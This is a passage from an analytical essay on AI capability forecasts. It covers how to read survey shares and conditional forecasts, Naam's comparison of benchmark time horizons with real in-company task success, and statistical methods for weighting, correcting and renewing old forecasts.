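The more serious problem was that a share of votes isn't a probability. One critic compared it to an election forecast, where a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote doesn't necessarily have a 55% chance of winning. A LEAP expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 77% "slow" should answer 23%, even though they think "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote. An expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone chooses "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody does also has an expected share of 23%. The expected share equals the probability that "rapid"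 wins only in an all-or-nothing case like this.

In November 2025 the Institute corrected its report and online summary, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Nobody can work out the experts' own probabilities from these answers, because the survey didn't ask how sure they were. An article that still quotes a "23% chance" from the original summary has the right number but misstates what it measures.

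### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would describe what happens if AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the group's supporting documents implied that its forecasters allowed for the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, but some of them explicitly assumed there wouldn't be one. An older forecast from the group may therefore not be comparable with a new one, depending on who made it.

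A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an event if some condition holds. To turn it into an ordinary forecast, a reader needs two more numbers. If $E$ is the event and $C$ is the condition, then

$$P(E)=P(E\mid C)\,P(C)+P(E\mid \text{not }C)\,\bigl(1-P(C)\bigr).$$

For example, a forecaster might give an automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down. A reader might think that a slowdown has a 40% chance of happening and would reduce the coder's chance to 10%. That reader's overall forecast should be $0.5\times0.6+0.1\times0.4$, or 34%. The reader can use the forecaster's 50% even if they disagree about how likely a slowdown is.

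If a new law or an agreement among companies halted the largest training runs in early 2027, the 50% would no longer apply. The forecaster made no claim about a world with such a halt, so a missed date wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong, just as cancelling a match doesn't show that a bet on the winner was bad.

The condition doesn't exclude technical obstacles, however. If the automated coder came late because developers ran short of data or computing power, the miss would count against the forecaster. Infobae reports that during its study of Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of major obstacles of this kind over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind several times and wasn't confident.

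Partial slowdowns make it hard to tell whether a forecast's conditions still hold. OpenAI estimates that its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, partly because existing staff moved to it from other work. Those moves may have slowed the development of new capabilities a little, even without a pause or a law. If every such decision cancelled a forecast, no forecast could be judged wrong for missing its date. Forecasters can prevent this by saying in advance what would count as a slowdown, such as a legal limit on training that lasts at least six months.

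Conditional forecasts are also harder to score than they look. Suppose that, without government intervention, an event would happen by 2028 in 50 of 100 possible futures. In half of those 50, the fast progress alarms governments and they prevent the event. Nobody intervenes in the other 75 futures, and the event happens in 25 of them, or a third. A forecast of 50% "if nobody intervenes" was right about what would happen without intervention. But someone who scored many such forecasts and left out every case where a government intervened would conclude that the forecasters had expected progress too soon.

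### Naam's comparison with real work

In November 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasts from benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do inside the companies that build it. He estimated horizons for models METR hadn't measured, using METR's 80% time horizon and a rule of thumb that it doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. He then compared the estimates with data OpenAI and Google had published on tasks their own staff gave to AI.

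At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Benchmark estimates were roughly six hours, or 41 times Google's figure, and nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's. The forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

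A large gap would not by itself make a forecast of when AI will reach some level useless. If the real horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 33-fold in about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He says that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's own figures support him on this, but they also show faster progress at lower success rates. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table converts these percentages into rough time horizons, assuming that success falls with task length along the type of curve METR uses, and that tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours respectively.

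| Horizon on OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | About 5 months |
| 80% success | 12.7 minutes | 16.4 minutes | About 19 months |

The 80% figures are very uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. If they are roughly right, AI is getting better at long tasks about as fast as the benchmarks indicate, but it remains unreliable on short ones. The 50% rate may be good enough for a researcher who checks the result and tries again, but forecasts of fully automated research need a rate much closer to Naam's standard.

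### How much of the gap is real?

Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer needs. Naam acknowledges that a specialist who knows the work might be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the gaps by ten would leave factors of 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google, or about two doublings each.

A change in the mix of tasks could also hide some progress. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If staff moved a fifth of their requests from the first kind to the second, the overall success rate would fall by about 11 points even if the AI hadn't changed. People tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust a tool, though OpenAI's summary figures don't show how much this happened.

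Other tests support Naam's view that benchmark scores don't carry over fully to real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November evaluations, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Even so, recent models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

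METR warned from the start that its tasks differ from real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes its list of differences: a computer can score the answers, the AI doesn't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. That goes too far, because OpenAI's success on real tasks rose over the same months as the benchmark scores. But because of these differences, a forecaster who gets the benchmark right may still be wrong about the jobs.

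Naam's criticism applies less to the AI Futures Project's recent forecasts than to its original scenario. In August the group gave most weight to coding uplift, partly because it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need. Uplift is closer to what people care about, but the group relied heavily on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and it thought they probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

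In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart and says that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer to look at market indicators. AI companies' revenue, one such indicator, grew far faster in 2025 than AI Digest's respondents expected, which suggests that benchmark scores are not the only thing rising quickly. Customers may be paying mainly for work that a person still checks, which would make rapid revenue growth compatible with a 16-minute horizon at 80% success.

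## How much weight to give an old forecast

Someone who finds an old AI forecast can quote it, ignore it or correct it. A one-year limit makes that choice by date alone.

### The case for a one-year limit

AI changes so fast that even a careful forecast soon has an outdated starting value. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so a year-old forecast started from an eighth of today's level. Most readers won't check the starting value of every forecast they read, but an age limit would at least prompt them to look for a newer forecast.

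For benchmarks and revenue, the errors also tend to go in the same direction, with forecasts too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Averaging many old forecasts doesn't remove errors that mostly go in one direction.

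A fixed limit is also harder to abuse than personal judgement. Someone who decides case by case can keep the old forecasts they like and dismiss the others as out of date.

### Where the limit fails

A one-year age limit still admits some forecasts that are already wrong. Forecasts of FrontierMath scores made just before the o3 announcement went out of date within weeks, but readers applying the limit could have kept using them until the end of 2025.

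Discarding a forecast after a year also throws away reasoning that still holds. In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of AI progress would all keep working through 2028: larger training runs, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), giving models more computing time to answer, and better software for running agents. In October 2026 he judged that all four were still working, although about half of the article's numbers had been too low. He had also expected most of the economy to carry on much as normal for a while, and by his account it has.

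The limit makes no sense at all for scoring forecasters, since nobody would ever check their forecasts about 2030.

Newer forecasts can also be worse. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January that the model now predicted superintelligence in 2034. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. METR's report on Anthropic then pushed those estimates up, and by November the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A reader who switched from the group's April 2025 forecasts to the January ones had moved away from the view the forecasters later reached.

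That shows a new forecast can reflect passing opinion as well as new information. It doesn't prove the older forecasts were more accurate, since AGI hasn't arrived and Mowshowitz thinks some of the November revisions went too far.

A year is therefore a reasonable time to check a forecast again, but a poor reason to reject it.

### Combining an old forecast with a new one

Suppose a reader has an old forecast and a new one of the same quantity, such as the number of years until some event. Let $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ be the typical sizes of their errors, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between those errors. If the old forecast gets weight $w$ and the new one gets $1-w$, the mean squared error of the combination is

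$$w^2\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_{\text{old}}\sigma_{\text{new}}.$$

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

$$w=\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2-\rho\,\sigma_{\text{old}}\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+\sigma_{\text{new}}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{old}}\sigma_{\text{new}}}.$$

The table shows this calculation for an old forecast with a typical error of 2 years and a new one with a typical error of 1 year. The old forecast implies a wait of 10 years from today, and the new one a wait of 5.

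| Correlation between errors | Weight on the old forecast | Combined forecast | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 6.0 years | 0.89 years |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 5.5 years | 0.98 years |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 years | 1.00 year |

The old forecast gets no weight in the last row because the errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is what we would see at these error sizes if the new forecaster had already made full use of the old forecast. In that case, the old forecast's error equals the new forecast's error plus an unrelated error from the lack of later news. The covariance of the two errors is then $\sigma_{\text{new}}^2$, so their correlation is $\sigma_{\text{new}}/\sigma_{\text{old}}$, or one half. Averaging in the old forecast would only add back the error that the news removed.

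If the correlation is above 0.5, the old forecast gets a negative weight, so the combined forecast ends up further from the old one than the new forecast is. This could make sense when forecasters under-react to news, but readers rarely know the correlation well enough to try it.

In practice new forecasts are rarely perfect summaries of the evidence. Suppose the new forecast has all the old one's information, but also some random noise with variance $M$, while the news missing from the old forecast has variance $N$. The formula then simplifies to

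$$w=\frac{M}{M+N}.$$

If the new forecast contains three times as much news as noise, the old one deserves a quarter of the weight. If almost nothing has happened since the old forecast, most of the difference between the two is noise, and the old one deserves most of the weight.

AI forecasts show signs of such noise. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, one forecaster placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After a closer look at the numbers, they withdrew this and added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". Another reader tested how much of a revision the data could explain. The latest trend implied that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by February 2029, only about six months earlier than in the forecaster's previous post, but the forecaster had moved up the date for full automation by two years. The rest of the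 revision had to come from other beliefs, such as how much AI would speed up its own development.

The formula assumes that neither forecast is consistently too high or too low, so a reader should correct any known bias first. For quantities that grow exponentially, the formula works better on their logarithms. The table also shows that an old forecast adds little when a good new one exists. Even if the two forecasts' errors are uncorrelated, the best possible combination is only 11% more accurate than the new forecast alone.

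### Correcting an old forecast

If an old forecast has no good replacement, or its reasoning is worth keeping, a reader can update it in eight steps.

1. Score whatever has resolved, including other forecasts by the same person or method.
2. Replace the starting value with the current one.
3. Re-estimate the growth rate from recent data.
4. Translate the forecast if the benchmark or milestone has changed.
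5. Check whether the conditions it assumed still hold.
6. Adjust the probabilities for time that has passed without the event.
7. Widen the range if the forecaster's past ranges were too narrow.
8. Compare the result with a fresh forecast.

The starting value and the growth rate should be assessed separately because they can be wrong for different reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

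If a forecast gets the level of the horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, it is off by about 1.2 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that shifts the forecast date by almost five months, however far away the target is. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts the date by four months for a target ten doublings away, and by eight months for one twenty doublings away. So the level matters more for near targets, and the growth rate matters more for distant ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

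Replacing a forecast's starting value can be difficult when the measure has a new edition. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR recalculated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. If a forecast started from one of the other 19, its starting value has no exact equivalent on the new tasks.

A stable past growth rate can still change, so it helps to ask what caused the growth. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes Anthropic's recent acceleration partly to its effort to catch up with rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR, by contrast,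 attributed most of it to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute. Growth should slow when budgets stop rising if spending is the cause, but it could get faster still if AI is. A reader who can't tell which is the cause can calculate the forecast both ways.

The reason to widen an old forecast's range is that many forecasters are overconfident, not that the forecast is old. If a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the answer 80% of the time, they will still do so two years later, although a newer forecast could be narrower. If the ranges have contained only 60% of the answers, and the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should be about 1.5 times as wide.

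### A FrontierMath forecast, step by step

In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. A reader might have found this forecast at the start of January 2026, when it was less than five months old.

The first step shows that it has already failed, because the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. He also expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%. The Forecasting Research Institute's lower figure for the hard problems was also above 23%. The forecaster later described these forecasts as rushed.

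The next step is to restart the projection from 40.7%, using a growth rate that can't take the score past 100%. One option is the growth rate of the odds, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. A score of 32% is odds of 0.47, and 97% is odds of 32.3. If both forecasts refer to the end of the year, Todd expected the odds to grow 69-fold in four years, or about 2.9-fold per year.

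That rate was reasonable. Epoch AI's highest score for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, was 18.7%. The odds tripled as the score rose from there to 40.7% in a year. The starting value was a bigger problem. If the odds grow 2.9-fold per year, a score of 32% at the end of 2026 implies only 14% at the end of 2025, which is lower than o3's score.

Applying his growth rate to the new starting value gives

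$$0.686\times 2.9\approx 2.0,$$

which is a score of 66% at the end of 2026.

By January the definition hadn't changed, and the forecast's conditions still held because the sources of progress Todd relied on were still working. Time passing without the event matters less when forecasting a record score than when forecasting a date, but the current record similarly rules out some outcomes. The record stood at 40.7% and can't fall, so the chance of it ending 2026 below that was now zero.

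The range should be wide, because a single model could cause another jump. The best score before o3 was 2%. From that starting point, the odds had grown 34-fold during the year, and another year of the same growth would take the score to 96%. If growth instead slowed to half its rate on a logarithmic scale, the score would reach 54%. The corrected forecast is therefore 66%, with a range of 54% to 96%.

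The last step is to find a fresh forecast. Todd would have been a good person to ask, since he says he had corrected the mistakes behind his earlier forecasts by the end of 2025. Averaging 66% with a simple extension of the previous year's trend would have added almost no information, because the extension gives 67% and starts from the same value.

By September 2026, the best score was 94%. The original forecast was 62 points too low, and the corrected forecast was 28 points too low. Some of the remaining error may come from the June correction of faulty problems in FrontierMath. If every faulty problem had counted against the models, the starting value of 40.7% would become 70% on the new version, and the corrected forecast would rise to 87%.

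| Starting value | Yearly growth in odds | Projection for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's implied 14% | 2.9 times | 32% |
| 40.7% | 2.9 times | 66% |
| 40.7% | 34 times | 96% |
| 70% (highest estimate for the corrected version) | 2.9 times | 87% |

This is only one case, and a range that reaches 96% is easier to justify after seeing the result. But the most useful correction didn't require hindsight, because anyone could look up the current score.

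### Forecasts that give only a date

The method works less well when a forecaster gives a date without a probability. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its description of powerful AI included intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this forecast testable and explained why its writer was sceptical.

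Anthropic's wording doesn't show how confident it was. Suppose it meant a 60% chance of powerful AI by the end of March 2027, including a 40% chance by the end of 2026. If 2026 ends without powerful AI, the chance of it arriving by the end of March falls from 60% to 33%. If Anthropic meant 90%, including 60% by the end of 2026, the same chance falls only from 90% to 75%.

A reader can't choose between these, so the date is more useful as a record of what Anthropic believed. The AI Futures Project's November forecast of AI that can automate all white-collar work is better for planning because it gives a range of probabilities. It describes a slightly different milestone and assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but a reader can adjust for both.

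### When no fresh forecast exists

Often the easiest solution is to ask the original forecaster whether they still believe the forecast. Even an answer like "it's now too low" is useful, since it gives the direction of the error.

If that isn't possible, a reader can use a revision to a related forecast as a guide. If a forecaster has moved their date for the automated coder a year and a half earlier, the reader might expect their AGI date to move earlier too. This works only if both dates depend on the same things. Better coding tools, for example, are weak evidence of when robots will be good enough for physical work.

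The reader can also extend the trend from the current level, using both the long-run growth rate and the recent one. A large gap between the two results is worth reporting, because it reflects uncertainty about whether the recent pace will last. For planning, the range matters more than the central estimate. Mowshowitz argues that people should prepare for superintelligence in 2027, but that a plan that fails if superintelligence takes longer is also a bad plan.

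Some questions, such as whether a particular government will pass a law, have no growth curve to extend. A reader can still adjust the old probability for the time that has passed and quote it with its date and any major news since.

### Should readers expect faster progress than old forecasts?

Many forecasts of AI capabilities were too low, but replacing the starting value and growth rate in an old forecast already corrects for much of this. In the FrontierMath case, those two steps raised the forecast from 32% to 66%. Doubling it again because forecasters usually guess too low would have given more than 100%.

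Any further shift should depend on how often the corrected forecasts are still too low, and on how many independent examples there are. Suppose the average past error is $b$, individual errors vary around it by $s$, and there are $n$ independent examples. If forecasters' lasting biases typically have size $\tau$, a reasonable shift is

$$b\times\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2/n}.$$

For example, suppose corrected forecasts have been too low by one doubling on average, individual errors vary by 1.5 doublings, and lasting biases of about one doubling are common. The right upward shift is then 0.57 of a doubling if the average comes from three independent examples, and 0.84 if it comes from twelve. AI forecasts provide few independent examples, so a partial shift is safer than a full one.

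The direction in which to adjust an old forecast also depends on its subject. Shifting the forecast upward is reasonable for benchmark scores, but not for public concern about AI or growth in computing power.

A forecast of job automation may need to be moved later even when the benchmark forecast it relies on needs to be moved earlier. Naam found a 100-fold gap between AI 2027's forecasts and real work, which is about seven doublings. Closing it would take a little over two years if real-world time horizons doubled every four months, but more than ten years at the 19-month doubling time that OpenAI's data roughly imply for an 80% success rate.

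### How often to renew a forecast

Someone who relies on a forecast has to decide how often to update it. If news arrives steadily and a probability typically changes by 20 points in a year, a year-old forecast has an expected loss of 0.04 on the Brier score. A forecast updated at regular intervals is, on average, half an interval old, so the average loss is 0.02 with yearly updates, 0.005 with quarterly updates and 0.0017 with monthly ones.

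Moving from yearly to quarterly updates brings most of the benefit. Monthly updates add very little, and could make forecasts worse if each round adds noise. LEAP surveys its panel every month but doesn't ask every question each time. The AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates in 2026, and published them in April, August and November.

Some quantities need more frequent updates. The productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported from using its best model doubled within a few months, according to The Indian Express. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents, valued at list prices, rose 62% between September and October. A three-month-old estimate of either could be badly out of date, although one month of fast growth doesn't establish a trend.

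A fixed schedule for updating forecasts isn't enough, because AI news also comes in jumps, such as the o3 announcement. It makes sense to update early whenever a result falls outside the forecaster's 80% range.

Medical researchers have a way to measure how long information stays current. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) studied 100 systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials of a treatment. They looked for signals that a review needed updating, such as a change of at least 50% in the size of a main effect, a change in its statistical significance, or new evidence of harm. They found a signal for 57 reviews. Half of the reviews lasted at least 5.5 years without one, but 23% had a signal within two years and 15% within one.

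A single expiry date would have worked badly for these reviews, because almost a quarter went out of date within two years and most of the others stayed current for much longer.

The researchers used survival analysis, which can include reviews that were still current when the study ended. The same method would work for AI forecasts. Suppose someone follows ten forecasts and two go out of date at six months, so 80% survive. Two more are too recent to follow past six months, which leaves six. If three of those six go out of date at twelve months, half survive, and the estimated one-year survival is $0.8\times0.5$, or 40%. Counting the two recent forecasts as survivors would give 50%, which is too optimistic because they might still go out of date by twelve months.

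The age of an AI survey should also be counted from when people gave their answers, rather than from publication. Shojania and colleagues found that 7% of the reviews were already out of date when they were published. Within a year of the end of the search for trials, only 4% had a signal that they were out of date, compared with 15% within a year of publication, so much of the apparent ageing had happened before publication. AI Impacts' 2024 survey was already 21 months old on the day it came out.

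At any given time, reviews on heart and circulation topics were going out of date at 2.7 times the rate of reviews on other topics. The rate was 2.15 times as high when the original trials had disagreed with one another. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that reviews have a median life of just under three years in fields that publish a lot of research. By analogy, AI forecasts might expire sooner in fast-moving subjects or where forecasters disagree, but that needs testing.

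An out-of-date conclusion isn't always wrong. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* examined 204 updated reviews that combined trial results for a main outcome, and found that the conclusions had changed in only 8. However, 111 of the 204 had no new trials to add to that analysis, so there was often little reason for the conclusions to change.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's records let us make this measurement very roughly for AGI forecasts. Here, a median counts as out of date once the forecaster has moved it by more than a year. Between November 2020 and July 2025, the two set ten medians whose starting months are at least roughly known. These lasted from 3 to 32 months, and half lasted less than nine. The three from 2025 lasted six months or less. The two forecasters influence each other, and they published more often in 2025, which makes short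 lifetimes easier to detect.
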